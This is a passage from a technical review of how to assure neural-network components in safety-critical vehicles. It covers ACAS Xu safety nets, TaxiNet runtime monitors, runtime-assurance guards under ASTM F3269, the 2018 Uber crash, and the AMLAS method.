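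Christensen and colleagues also match the method to machine learning objectives in a concept paper from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. One objective is to set a numerical limit on how much worse a model may do on new inputs than on its training data. Limits derived from statistical theory are usually too loose to be useful for large networks. For a safety net, the limit is zero on the listed states because they were all in the training data. Two other objectives are to verify the trained model, and the version that runs on the aircraft, against the requirements. The comparison with the table does this for every listed state. The matching is the designers' own interpretation of the objectives, but it is hard to fault on these points.

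### Points and boxes

Checking every listed state does not show how the network behaves between them. The original safety net, which Damour and colleagues published in 2021, also covered the states in between. As Christensen and colleagues describe it, the method divided the input space into boxes whose edges lay on the table's steps. For each box, a verification tool tried to prove that every advisory the network could give inside it was consistent with the table. A fast approximate tool ran first, and slower ones, including Reluplex, checked the boxes it could not decide. Any box that the tools failed to confirm went into the store.

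The 2021 study gave a stronger result over a narrower range of situations. It covered 304,000 boxes, all with both aircraft at fixed speeds and no time left before they lost vertical separation. The 2026 version covers every listed time and both directions of manoeuvre, but only at separate points rather than across whole boxes.

Rounding ensures that the network never receives an input between two listed states, so the point-by-point check is sufficient for the network. Rounding also makes the intruder's position less precise. HCAS lists bearings 9 degrees apart, so an intruder 5,000 feet away may be almost 400 feet to one side of the position the system uses.

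Whether that is acceptable depends on how the specification defines behavior between listed states. Christensen and colleagues report that the original table-based systems interpolate between those states, and they call their own rounding a deliberate departure. Boniol and colleagues, however, describe ACAS Xu itself as choosing the nearest listed state. The 2026 check is complete if rounding is part of the specification, but if interpolation is, the check leaves nearly all of the continuous space unproved.

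### A smaller problem than the real one

HCAS also fixes the speed of both aircraft at 200 feet per second (about 118 knots), whereas the ACAS Xu standard covers speeds from 0 to 600 knots. It covers ranges up to 56,000 feet, but the standard requires surveillance out to about 85,000 feet for head-on encounters. VCAS covers climbs and descents of up to 6,000 feet per minute, against a design maximum of 10,000. Christensen and colleagues estimate that the full ACAS Xu specification, divided into similar steps, would have about 1.2 billion states, compared with 53,792 for one HCAS network. They warn against treating their file sizes as estimates for a certified system.

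The memory savings need the same caution. Christensen and colleagues compare their safety nets with a table of at least 4 GiB and report that HCAS is almost a thousand times smaller. But the large table is for a system in which both speeds vary. Boniol and colleagues count about 450 million states in the ACAS Xu tables, some 200 times as many as in HCAS.

The safety net gives only the final advisory, and only for listed states, so a plain list with one byte per state could do the same job. The list would take about 2 MiB for HCAS and 35 MiB for VCAS, less than the safety net in both cases. Christensen and colleagues expect a more compact file format to reduce the VCAS safety net to about 20 MiB, but packing two advisories into each byte would reduce the list to about 17 MiB. At the scale of the full specification, a plain list would need more than a gigabyte for each part of the problem.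 A network might be worth having there, but the published results don't settle whether it is.

### The same decisions with no network

In April 2026 Boniol and colleagues compressed the ACAS Xu tables exactly, without any learned component. They used binary decision diagrams, which work like flow charts of yes-or-no questions, each about one bit of the input, that lead to an output. Where two parts of the chart would be identical, the diagram stores one copy and uses it in both places. Collision avoidance suits this method because neighbouring states usually call for the same advisory.

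They wrote each state as 30 bits, using a code in which neighbouring values differ by a single bit, so that similar states would share more of the diagram. They built a separate diagram for each advisory and checked that every state belonged to exactly one. The order of the questions greatly affects a diagram's size. For one table, a better order cut the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

The finished program takes 1.8 to 2.8 MB for each table, or about 12 MB for all five, and covers 12 speeds for each aircraft. Boniol and colleagues compared it with every entry in the tables and found no differences. Part of the saving comes from leaving out the costs, since a table of only the final advisories would take about 94 MB instead of 944. The diagrams are still more than 30 times smaller than that. On four small embedded computers, the diagrams needed 3 to 7 microseconds per decision on average,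 compared with 72 to 514 for the older neural networks.

Boniol and colleagues also tested the accuracy of five of the 45 older networks that Reluplex had analysed, by comparing them with the tables. The networks agreed with the tables 92 to 99 per cent of the time in states where the table gives "clear of conflict", but only 57 to 70 per cent of the time in states that need a manoeuvre.

"Clear of conflict" covers large, uniform regions that a network learns easily, while the regions that call for a turn are narrow and have complicated edges, so an overall accuracy figure would mostly reflect the easy states. Not every disagreement is dangerous, since a network may give a weak left turn where the table has a strong one. But an aircraft that relied on these networks alone would get the least reliable advice when it most needed it. The newer networks could have a similar imbalance despite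 their averages of 99.65 and 97.77 per cent. In a safety net the imbalance would do no harm, because the store corrects every disagreement.

### A complete specification can still be wrong

Boniol and colleagues used exact diagrams of the tables to test the ten Reluplex properties on the tables themselves. Four of the ten failed on at least one table. One of these four requires a strong right turn when an intruder is close and approaching from the left, and two of the five tables violate it.

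Some of the failures may come from applying the properties more widely than Katz and colleagues intended, since they wrote several for a single network. Even so, either the tables contain some bad advice or the properties describe the wrong behaviour. Engineers can't determine which by calculation and have to go back to what the aircraft should do. A safety net reproduces any mistake in the table exactly, so a project that uses one still has to validate the table, e.g. by simulating encounters in which the aircraft follow its advice.

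### When a learned component is worth having

The exact diagrams are a problem for this view. If a specification lists the right output for every input, conventional software can reproduce it, and a network's only possible advantage is that it uses less space or time. In the published figures for ACAS Xu, the diagrams give exact answers, take up little space and run faster than the networks.

The diagrams have one clear weakness, which is that they store no costs. When several intruders are nearby, ACAS Xu combines the costs of each advisory across all of them. Boniol and colleagues estimate that adding the costs would take about 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. The 2026 safety nets don't provide the costs either, because Christensen and colleagues trained them to output only the winning advisory. A network that reproduced the costs might still be useful, but its developers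 would have to bound its errors in the costs as well as in the final choice.

A learned component is more useful when the specification limits its behaviour without dictating it. For example, the survey drone must stay inside its block of air but may take any path within it, and a network might find a smoother or more efficient path than an engineer would. The requirement is simple to state in terms of position and speed. *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) cites several methods that prove the safety of systems like this, whose networks receive only a few sensor readings, but notes that these methods become intractable when the input is an image.

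### TaxiNet and the weakest assumption

No table lists the right output for every possible photograph, so Păsăreanu and colleagues leave the network out of the proof and work out what the rest of the system needs from the network.

The idea has been applied to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. A camera photographs the taxiway, and a 24-layer network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and the angle at which it is pointing. A controller uses both estimates to steer. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centreline and point no more than 35 degrees away from it.

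In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft is to the left of the taxiway, in the centre (within 2.7 metres of the line) or to the right, and it points left, straight ahead or right. The controller can turn left, turn right or go straight. The first check assumed that every estimate is correct and found no way for the aircraft to break either limit, so any remaining danger comes from wrong estimates.

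The next step instead allows the network to output anything. An algorithm finds every sequence of events that ends in a violation and traces it back to the last estimate that could have prevented the violation. Removing those estimates leaves a set of permitted sequences, which Păsăreanu and colleagues call the weakest assumption because it excludes no safe sequence. The modelled aircraft stays within its limits if and only if the network satisfies this assumption.

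Suppose the aircraft is on the right of the taxiway and pointing right. If it goes straight, it leaves the taxiway, and if it turns right, it exceeds the permitted angle. Only a left turn is safe. The controller turns left for three of the nine possible estimates:

- on the right, pointing right, which is correct
- in the centre, pointing right
- on the right, pointing straight ahead

In this position, the network can be wrong about either the distance or the angle without causing harm, but not both. Engineers can use such rules as requirements when they train and test the network, and Boeing has been doing so to help define what TaxiNet must do. The rules are also easier to meet than a requirement to estimate the exact position in every image.

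### Checking the assumption in operation

Someone still has to show that the network satisfies the assumption. Pasareanu's *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* describes a formal proof of this as difficult and perhaps impossible, because such networks are large and cameras encounter a wide range of conditions. The paper proposes checking the assumption while the system runs and switching to a fail-safe state as soon as an estimate violates it.

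A monitor cannot compare the estimate with the true position, because the aircraft relies on the camera to find its position. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore derive a stricter assumption that refers only to the sequence of estimates. For the simplest model, the resulting monitor has seven states. With distance divided into 101 intervals instead of three, it has 301 states, and the calculation takes 82 seconds on a laptop.

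The monitor does not need the true position because the model is so regular. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead, and each command always has the same effect. The monitor can therefore use the estimates to determine what the controller will command, and use the commands to work out where the aircraft must be. Its seven states are the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. If the estimates always lead the controller to command going straight, the monitor never flags a problem, because in the model an aircraft that only goes straight never leaves the centreline.

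A real aircraft drifts in a crosswind or when its brakes pull unevenly. After enough drift, the monitor would be tracking a position the aircraft had left, and it could approve an estimate that led the aircraft off the taxiway. The guarantee makes no assumptions about the camera or the network, but it depends entirely on the model of the aircraft's motion. Păsăreanu and colleagues expect the method to extend to more realistic models, an extension that seems essential for this application.

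The monitor may also interrupt the system too often. Păsăreanu and colleagues estimated the network's error rates from 11,108 images and calculated the probability of a violation over journeys of different lengths. The probability approached 1 as the journey grew longer, though more slowly for a more accurate version of the network.

At the published error rates, an aircraft that starts in the centre and pointing straight ahead would be stopped by the monitor within two steps about 8 per cent of the time. There is a 29 per cent chance that wrong estimates make the controller turn right, which leaves the aircraft on the right and pointing right. There is then a 26 per cent chance that the next estimate is one of the six forbidden ones. The 8 per cent also includes the smaller chance of a similar error on the left. The model ends when the monitor stops the system, so the proof does not cover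 what the aircraft does next. Braking to a halt is a reasonable response on a taxiway, but an aircraft in flight would need a different one.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses the same images to calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway or turn too far. It replaces the camera and network with a table of error rates measured on those images. When the aircraft was pointing straight ahead, for example, the network recognised this in 67.5 per cent of images. The analysis estimates risk but provides no guarantee, and it assumes that the images in operation resemble the test images, which depends on light and weather. The monitor keeps the modelled aircraft safe without this assumption, which is needed only to predict how often the monitor will intervene.

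The monitor acts as a guard, but its rule comes from a proof about the system rather than from an engineer's judgement of which outputs look suspicious.

### Proving part of the domain and testing the rest

A project may be able to prove safety in some of its permitted conditions but not in others. *ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) is a tool that combines proofs with other evidence in one assurance case. The user divides the system into components and writes an assume-guarantee contract for each. A contract can rest on a proof checked by the program Lean, on simulated tests, or on an assumption such as a manufacturer's specification. The tool then calculates a lower limit on the probability that the whole system meets its requirement and records which evidence supports each part.

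One example is a car that brakes automatically when it gets too close to the vehicle in front. It measures the distance with a radar, a laser, and a camera with a neural network, and uses the median of the three readings. The manufacturer guarantees the radar if the vehicle in front is wide enough, and the laser if there is no rain or snow, but nobody guarantees the camera.

When both guarantees apply, the median is accurate whatever the camera reports. Suppose the true distance is 20 metres and the radar and laser are each within half a metre of it, at 19.8 and 20.3. If the camera reports 90, the median is 20.3, and if it reports 2, the median is 19.8. Whenever two of the three readings are inside the permitted range, the median is too. The proof uses no information about the network, so developers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

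Both guarantees applied in 35 per cent of the simulated scenes, so Vin and colleagues could run all their tests on the other 65 per cent. After eight hours of simulation, they could claim that the car kept its distance with a probability of at least 94.59 per cent, compared with 91.55 per cent when they tested the whole system without using the proof. In a second example, a drone flying along a wall in wind, the figures were 99.81 per cent with the proof and 99.61 per cent without it.

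The proofs for the car took a long time to write by hand. The AI coding tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for the drone, which was about as complicated, in a few minutes. Using it does not weaken the result, because Lean checks a proof in the same way whoever wrote it, and ScenicProver generates the statements to be proved directly from the contracts. It does shift the work towards writing contracts that describe the right behaviour.

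Combining proof and testing helps, but the figure for the car still allows a failure in about one scene in 18. It also rests on assumptions about the sensors and on an assumed 99 per cent chance that the brakes slow the car as expected. Vin and colleagues simulated the camera by adding a small random error to the true distance instead of using a neural network. A real network might make much larger errors, several in a row, in the same rain and snow where the laser's guarantee no longer applies. They leave the difference between simulation and the real world to future work.

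## The case for guarding the learned component

The proof about the braking car held whatever the camera network reported, because the radar and laser could always outvote it. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024, revised June 2025) recommends a similar approach for whole safety cases. It advises projects to claim as little as possible for the learned component and to rest the safety claim instead on a guard, a simpler component that can override the learned one.

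### Claiming little for the network

Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assured only if someone can justify a claim that its failures will not exceed a stated rate. Engineers can work towards such a claim by fault avoidance, building a component so carefully that it contains few or no faults. They can also use fault tolerance, catching the errors that faults cause before those errors do harm. Where some failures are acceptable, they can plan to recover from them.

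Aircraft software relies mainly on fault avoidance, which requires a near-complete understanding of the software. Engineers lack that understanding of neural networks, so Bloomfield and Rushby turn to fault tolerance. They call this approach the dependability perspective. Under the trustworthiness perspective, engineers seek assurance for the network itself through careful training, testing and analysis. A project can fall anywhere between the two, depending on how much its assurance case relies on the network working correctly. If the case doesn't rely on this at all, it must hold even for the worst output the network could produce.

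Engineers had used similar methods before, when they built commercial software of unknown quality into critical systems. As with the braking car, one advantage is that developers can change the untrusted part without redoing the verification. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, add that verifying the guard gets no harder as the network becomes more complex. But they expect a project to have some confidence in the network. If the guard overrode the network every few minutes, the system would be safe but nearly useless.

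### From flight control to an industry standard

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to the Simplex architecture, which control engineers described in 1998. A high-performance controller normally runs the system. A simpler controller, which engineers can verify, takes over while it can still keep the system safe. The aerospace industry calls this runtime assurance.

Hobbs and colleagues give an example in which the unverified controller is a human. In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly 9 g over Arizona. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than 10 seconds. Its automatic ground collision avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system could do this without diagnosing the pilot, because it relied on the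 position of the ground and the aircraft's predicted response to a pull-up.

The standards body ASTM International published a practice for unmanned aircraft, F3269, in 2017 and revised it in 2021. The current edition, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), covers any "complex function" that has not gone through accepted aviation design assurance, and it names machine learning as an example. The practice surrounds the function with four assured parts:

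- an input manager, which checks incoming data
- a safety monitor, which looks for misbehaviour
- a recovery function, which produces a safe alternative command
- a switch, which passes on either the original command or the alternative

According to Nagarajan and colleagues, who worked on the revision, the parts that guard a learned component need the level of assurance that the complex function would otherwise have needed. If a steering function is critical enough to need the highest level, the guard around a steering network needs it too. The project still has to do the demanding work, but on a component that engineers know how to assure.

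F3269 also limits where a project may use the arrangement. The designer identifies the operating points where a monitor can detect misbehaviour and those where a recovery function can keep the aircraft safe. The aircraft may operate only where both are available. Where either is missing, the designer can develop another monitor or recovery function, or prohibit operation. That prohibition is a project constraint, and its extent depends on what the guard can do rather than on how well the network performs.

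### How far from the wall the guard must act

Suppose the survey drone flies at 20 m/s straight towards the boundary of V, its permitted block of air. One metre from the boundary, it is still inside V but can no longer avoid leaving. Hobbs and colleagues distinguish states that satisfy a safety rule now from "safe" states, in which the system can go on satisfying it. The guard therefore has to act while the drone is still in a safe state.

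If the drone approaches at speed v, the guard takes time t to react, and the drone then slows down at a constant rate a, the guard must act at a distance of at least

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

At 20 m/s, with a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking of 4 m/s², the drone travels 10 m before it starts to brake and another 50 m before it stops. The guard must therefore act 60 m from the wall. In F3269's terms, the wall is the predefined bound and the 60 m line is the trigger threshold.

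| Approach speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking | Total | Part of the 400 m square inside the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 3.1 m | 5.6 m | 94% |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 12.5 m | 17.5 m | 83% |
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 50 m | 60 m | 49% |

With a fixed threshold of 60 m, the network would control the drone over less than half the field. The company could recover most of the area by limiting the drone to 5 m/s. Alternatively, the guard could continuously recalculate the distance from the drone's speed towards the wall, so that a drone flying parallel to the wall could come much closer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, a 2026 paper on Simplex designs, describes a similar choice for more complicated vehicles. A fixed safe region takes little computation to check in flight, but it tends to exclude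 many safe states.

### What the argument still has to prove

The formula is simple, and engineers could verify a program that calculates it. Most of the work is showing that the numbers match the real drone.

The position estimate may be wrong by up to 2 m, so the guard has to act when the estimated distance is 62 m. The estimate must also come from a source that the network cannot corrupt. *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems* (2023) requires trusted inputs for the monitor and assurance that no failure of the learned component can make the monitor fail. For instance, if the network overloaded a processor it shared with the guard, a delay of one second would reduce the remaining distance by 20 m.

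The speed in the formula is speed over the ground. A drone flying at 20 m/s through the air with a tailwind of 8 m/s approaches the wall at 28 m/s and needs 112 m. The formula also assumes that the speed stays constant while the guard reacts, but a faulty network might be accelerating the drone. If a drone approaching at 20 m/s accelerated at 4 m/s² for that half-second, it would reach 22 m/s and need 71 m. The company could move the threshold or add a separate speed limiter. Under F3269, the designer must account for the whole sequence, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.

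The braking figure needs evidence from the drone in its worst permitted condition. If a heavy camera reduced the braking to 3 m/s² and the guard still acted at 60 m, the drone would cross the wall at 10 m/s and stop about 17 m outside V. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a guarantee derived from a model no longer holds when the real vehicle differs significantly from the model. Designers can allow for this by calculating with a range of values, which widens the margin. Planning for 3 m/s² would raise the threshold from 60 m to 77 m.

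The drone must also be safe after the override. A multirotor can stop and hover, but only until its battery runs down, so the case also needs a claim about landing. A fixed-wing drone cannot stop in the air. At 20 m/s and a bank of 30 degrees, its turning radius is about 71 m, so it would need roughly 81 m, including the reaction time, to turn away from a wall straight ahead. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another recovery, which the German Aerospace Center chose for a study of low-altitude cargo flights. If the aircraft violates its geofence (a virtual boundary like the walls of V), the system ends the flight before it can reach a populated area. Bringing the aircraft down counts as safe here because the route keeps it over unpopulated land.

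A company that could support all these claims would no longer need to rely on the network to argue that the drone stays inside V. The 10,000 simulated flights would help show that the drone can complete a survey, and a flaw they did not reveal could interrupt the survey but could not take the drone through the wall.

### Guards that need to see

The drone's guard can use conventional navigation to find its position. Bloomfield and Rushby call a system assuredly guarded when assured guards can check and enforce its safety properties without using AI for perception or action. A system is unassuredly guarded when its guards depend on AI, usually to perceive their surroundings.

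Every guard needs a picture of the world, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a local model. For a car, this includes the road layout, traffic signs, and the positions of other road users. A guard also needs a domain model, which describes how those things behave, such as how quickly a car can brake. Engineers can write the domain model by hand and verify the program that uses it. But if a neural network produces the local model and omits a pedestrian, the guard will approve a path through that pedestrian even though its calculations are correct.

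The difficulty remains with newer models. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) recommend a Simplex design for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, because it separates what a model can do from the authority it has. They add that a monitor is valid only if the representations it observes are correct.

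### Eight architectures

Bloomfield and Rushby compare eight ways to arrange these parts. In the table, a "backup" is a conventionally engineered guard with its own simple, non-AI model of the world. An "action guard" is conventional software that checks planned movements against a local model built by learned perception.

| Architecture | What a project can claim | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learned perception and action, no guard | No assurance | The case depends entirely on the learned parts |
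| 2. Backup added | Assurance for the hazards the backup covers | The backup can override the learned parts and does not rely on them |
| 3. Action guard that shares the main system's local model | No assurance | Engineers can verify the guard's logic, but not the picture it uses |
| 4. Shared-model action guard and a backup | Assurance for the hazards the backup covers | The action guard prevents some situations that would trigger the backup |
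| 5. Action guard with separate learned perception and its own local model | No assurance | Neither model is assured, and nothing compares them |
| 6. Different perception systems build one local model for the planner and the action guard | Weak assurance | The diversity of the perception systems gives some reason to trust the model |
| 7. Diverse perception, an action guard and a backup | Assurance for the hazards the backup covers | The weakly assured layers reduce how often the backup must act |
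| 8. Diverse perception, an action guard, and several specialised backups | Assurance for the hazards the backups cover | An assured detector selects the backup that suits the current conditions |

Every design with strong assurance contains a backup. The learned layers make the backup intervene less often, but they don't let it handle additional hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a backup's coverage needs careful justification for a self-driving car. They regard the backup-only design as viable for a geofenced vehicle.

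They illustrate the benefit of the extra layers with an object in the road. The main system classifies it as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The backup cannot identify it and will brake hard at the last moment. An action guard that also treats the object as an unknown obstruction could change lanes earlier, so the backup would never have to act.

The verdict on the action guard with its own perception seems harsh. If the main system overlooks a pedestrian and the guard detects the person, the guard can still stop the car. Two unassured views of the scene do not make an assured one, and a guard acting on a false detection could create a new danger. But the same objections apply, to some extent, to a single model that combines two perception systems, since combining them can introduce errors.

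Of the eight, Bloomfield and Rushby favour the designs numbered 4, 7 and 8, in ascending order.

### The Uber crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found from the system's recorded data that the car's automated driving system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact.

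| Seconds before impact | Speed | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 4.2 | 45 mph | Vehicle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 mph | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Stationary, outside the car's path |
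| 2.5 | 45 mph | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system predicted an object's movement from its classification and its earlier positions. Whenever the classification changed, the system stopped using the earlier positions, so it did not detect that the pedestrian was steadily crossing the road.

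The system planned to steer around the object 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because it was worried about false alarms. The system was designed to brake hard after the delay only if this could prevent the collision entirely. Hard braking could not, so the system began to slow the vehicle gently and sounded an alert. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph.

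Adding an action guard with flawless braking calculations could not have stopped the car in time if the guard had used the same local model. The model placed nothing in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before the impact, so the guard would have had no reason to intervene earlier. By the formula used for the drone, a car at 45 mph needs about 39 m to stop if it reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 m/s², the most that Uber's system allowed. At 45 mph, the car covers that distance in nearly two seconds. A guard that began reacting 1.5 seconds before the impact could have reduced the impact speed to about 25 mph.

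A backup with its own sensors might have done better if it had tracked the pedestrian simply as an obstacle. The car, a Volvo, had factory-fitted systems to avoid hitting pedestrians, but these were inactive whenever Uber's system was under test. That left the operator as the recovery function. F3269 lets a person fill this role but requires a recovery function to be available when the monitor selects it.

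Bloomfield and Rushby call Uber's method of combining its sensors "particularly poor" and note that developers now use better ones. They object that nobody knows how to assure the better methods either.

### Why emergency braking covers too little

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that a simple collision detector connected to the brakes is an adequate backup for a self-driving car, because forward collisions are only one kind of accident. They cite a US study that sorted 5.9 million crashes involving human drivers into 37 categories. An automated car may also have accidents that human drivers do not. In tests by the American Automobile Association, automatic braking systems helped somewhat with rear-end collisions but not at all with sideways collisions at intersections.

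A car can also do harm without hitting anything. San Francisco reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responders. An emergency brake does not help when a robotaxi has stopped in front of a fire engine.

If the backup reacts to every close approach, the main system has to avoid safe manoeuvres that are likely to trigger it. Making the backup less sensitive would reduce false alarms but delay its response to real hazards. Uber's one-second delay was an extreme version of this compromise.

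Bloomfield and Rushby also give the opposite argument, that however many ways there are to get into danger, a car has few possible responses in the last second. It can brake or swerve, so a guard may not need to know what caused the emergency. This is persuasive for an obstacle straight ahead. At an intersection, though, braking might stop the car in the path of another vehicle, so the guard would have to perceive much more before it could choose.

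### Two systems that fail together

A guard with learned perception could detect hazards earlier and respond less abruptly. Nobody could assure it to the level a car needs, but perhaps it would rarely fail at the same time as the main system. If each system misses a pedestrian in 1 scene in 10,000 and the failures are independent, both miss the pedestrian in 1 scene in 100 million.

But some scenes are hard for any system. If a tenth of each system's failures occur in the same scenes, such as people in dark clothes on a wet road at night, both fail in 1 scene in 100,000. That is a thousand times the rate obtained by multiplying their separate failure rates. A test of 10,000 scenes would probably show no joint failures in either case, so the developers could not use it to decide which figure is right.

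Bloomfield and Rushby think full independence is infeasible to validate, although a project may find support for modest confidence in it or detect signs that it is absent. They doubt that any test set would have included the San Francisco accident in which a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw the person under the wheels of a Cruise robotaxi. Developers also seem to keep finding new difficult cases as they collect more.

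Diversity is still valuable. *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI agents for engineering and operations, cites nuclear experience in which the main concern was software faults shared by every identical copy, and the established defence was to use differently designed systems. Two teams that write different software are unlikely to make exactly the same coding error, but they may train their networks on data from similar streets and omit the same rare events. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that diverse perception is generally more reliable than a single system, but they object to claiming a particular numerical benefit without evidence.

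A simple, assured guard supports a different calculation because it may contain no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a guard "possibly perfect". Suppose the drone's network heads for the wall on 1 flight in 1,000, and the company is 99.9 per cent confident that the guard is fault-free. Even if a faulty guard failed every time, the chance of crossing the wall on any given flight would be about one in a million, provided that faults in the guard don't make the network's errors more common. The company need not claim that the network and the guard tend to fail in different situations, because a fault-free guard works in every situation it covers.

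### Layers that reduce demands on the backup

For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby's main reply is to use learned guards without basing the strongest claim on them. Nuclear power stations already arrange protection in layers. A control system runs the plant, and a limitation system intervenes to keep it operating within a safe envelope. If safety parameters still go out of range, an assured shutdown system starts a safe shutdown. The limitation system almost certainly reduces the number of shutdowns, which are disruptive and expensive, but the safety case depends on it less than on the shutdown system.

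In a car, a learned driving system could be paired with a diverse, safety-focused system, with a conventional emergency backup for both. The safety-focused system could use separate perception and a simpler local model. It could put a generous box around anything solid without having to decide whether the object is a cyclist or a pedestrian. This might have avoided the repeated reclassification in the Uber car, although Bloomfield and Rushby concede that even the simpler model is hard to assure.

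They also suggest that perception should start from the local model and predict what the sensors will report next. If a vehicle ahead has been visible for some time and suddenly disappears, a conventional system might delete it from the model. A predictive system would instead register a large error and look for an explanation, such as a white truck that has moved in front of the vehicle and is hard to distinguish from the clouds. The car could then slow down or change lanes before its sensors had identified the truck.

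Modest confidence in the learned component may be enough if the only claim about it is that it makes emergency braking rare. The claim about preventing accidents would still rest on the backup and cover only the accidents the backup can prevent.

### Smaller domains and simpler operations

Bloomfield and Rushby would widen that coverage with several backups, each for a small set of conditions that they call a micro-ODD. In slow traffic, the backup could be a forward-looking radar connected to the brakes. On a motorway, the backup could use cameras with conventional image processing to look further ahead and reduce speed earlier.

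One backup may not suit both low and high speeds because the stopping distances differ so much. With a reaction time of half a second and braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 12 m to stop from 10 m/s and about 79 m from 30 m/s. A guard that reacted to everything within 79 m would be intolerable in a traffic jam.

The design adds a detector that must recognise the current micro-ODD and select the right backup. Bloomfield and Rushby think its task is simple enough to assure, perhaps without AI, though recognising operating conditions is itself a problem. The changeover between backups also needs a safety argument. A car that reaches the back of a motorway queue passes from one micro-ODD to the other within seconds, and if the detector switches too early, the slow-traffic backup takes over at a speed it was not designed for.

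Their other reply is to change the operation so that a simple guard is enough. Their example is a shuttle bus on a dedicated, isolated track, which would not need sophisticated AI perception. A conventional guard could rely on the shuttle's speed, its position on the track, and the positions of any other shuttles. Many robots can work inside "virtual cages" on the same principle.

This replaces a difficult claim about perception with claims about brakes, position sensors, and a barrier that keeps people off the track, all of which engineers have long experience with. However, the shuttle can go only where there is a track, and a company that wants to serve ordinary streets has to take some credit for learned perception in its safety case. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the trustworthiness perspective has merit when engineers apply it well, and invite others to work out how much credit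 they could give a learned component.

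## The case for earning trust inside a declared domain

Suppose a car approaches a junction and the neural network that processes its camera images misses the stop sign. A radar connected to the brakes will not help, because the road ahead is clear until another vehicle crosses it. Unless the sign is already on the car's map, the car needs a component that can recognise it in an image, which in practice means a learned one. A company that wants to run the car on ordinary streets therefore has to claim in its safety case that the network detects nearly all the signs the car encounters.

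Engineers who hold the third view argue from tasks like this one. They accept that nobody can prove the network correct, and they are willing to add guards. But they think part of the safety claim has to rest on the network itself, through its data, training and tests. They tie the claim to a declared ODD because a project can collect data that represent a stated set of conditions, but not every road in the world.

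### From a hazard to a requirement

AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) is a method from the University of York for building this part of a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, using a stop-sign detector as the example.

| Stage | Claim it adds | Main evidence |
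|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | The component meets the safety requirements that the system places on it, in the defined environment | Hazard analysis; descriptions of the system and its surroundings |
| 2. Requirements | The machine learning requirements capture the intent of those safety requirements | Expert review or simulation |
| 3. Data | The data are good enough to develop and verify the model | Checks of relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance |
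| 4. Learning | The team developed the model in a suitable way | Development log; internal test results |
| 5. Verification | The model meets its requirements on data that the developers did not use | Independent tests; formal verification where feasible |
| 6. Deployment | The model still meets them inside the real system | Tests on the target hardware; a log of assumptions; monitoring |

The scoping stage comes before anyone has chosen a learning technique. The engineers ask how many stop signs a careful human driver would miss in 1,000 miles, how many signs the car will meet over that distance, and how much room it needs to stop. In the example, they arrive at three requirements:

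- The detector finds any stop sign on the car's path in 95 per cent of the frames in which the sign is within 80 metres.
- The chance of reporting a sign that does not exist is below 1 per cent in each frame.
- The reported position is within 1.2 metres of the true one.

These figures can be interpreted only together with the car's other systems. If the camera takes 30 frames a second, an error rate just under 1 per cent produces a phantom stop sign about every three seconds, so the decision software has to wait for several detections before it brakes.

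The team also needs a limit for each sign, because the 95 per cent figure for frames doesn't show how the misses are spread. At 30 mph the car covers 80 metres in about six seconds, and the camera takes about 180 frames. Missing nine scattered frames would do no harm. But if the team pools the frames from all its test signs, a detector that completely misses 1 sign in 20, perhaps because a branch hides part of it, can get the same score.

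In the requirements stage, the engineers turn these statements into quantities they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues use mean average precision, a standard score that combines how many signs the detector finds, how many of its detections are correct, and how well its boxes overlap the true ones. The model has to score at least 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign.

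This translation is a weak point because the score measures overlap in the image, while the safety requirement is in metres on the road. A model can also have a high average score and still do poorly on one of the three requirements. Paterson and colleagues expect the team to show that any model scoring 0.90 also satisfies the original three. They also list the choice of precise metrics as a question AMLAS leaves open.

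### Data in place of a specification

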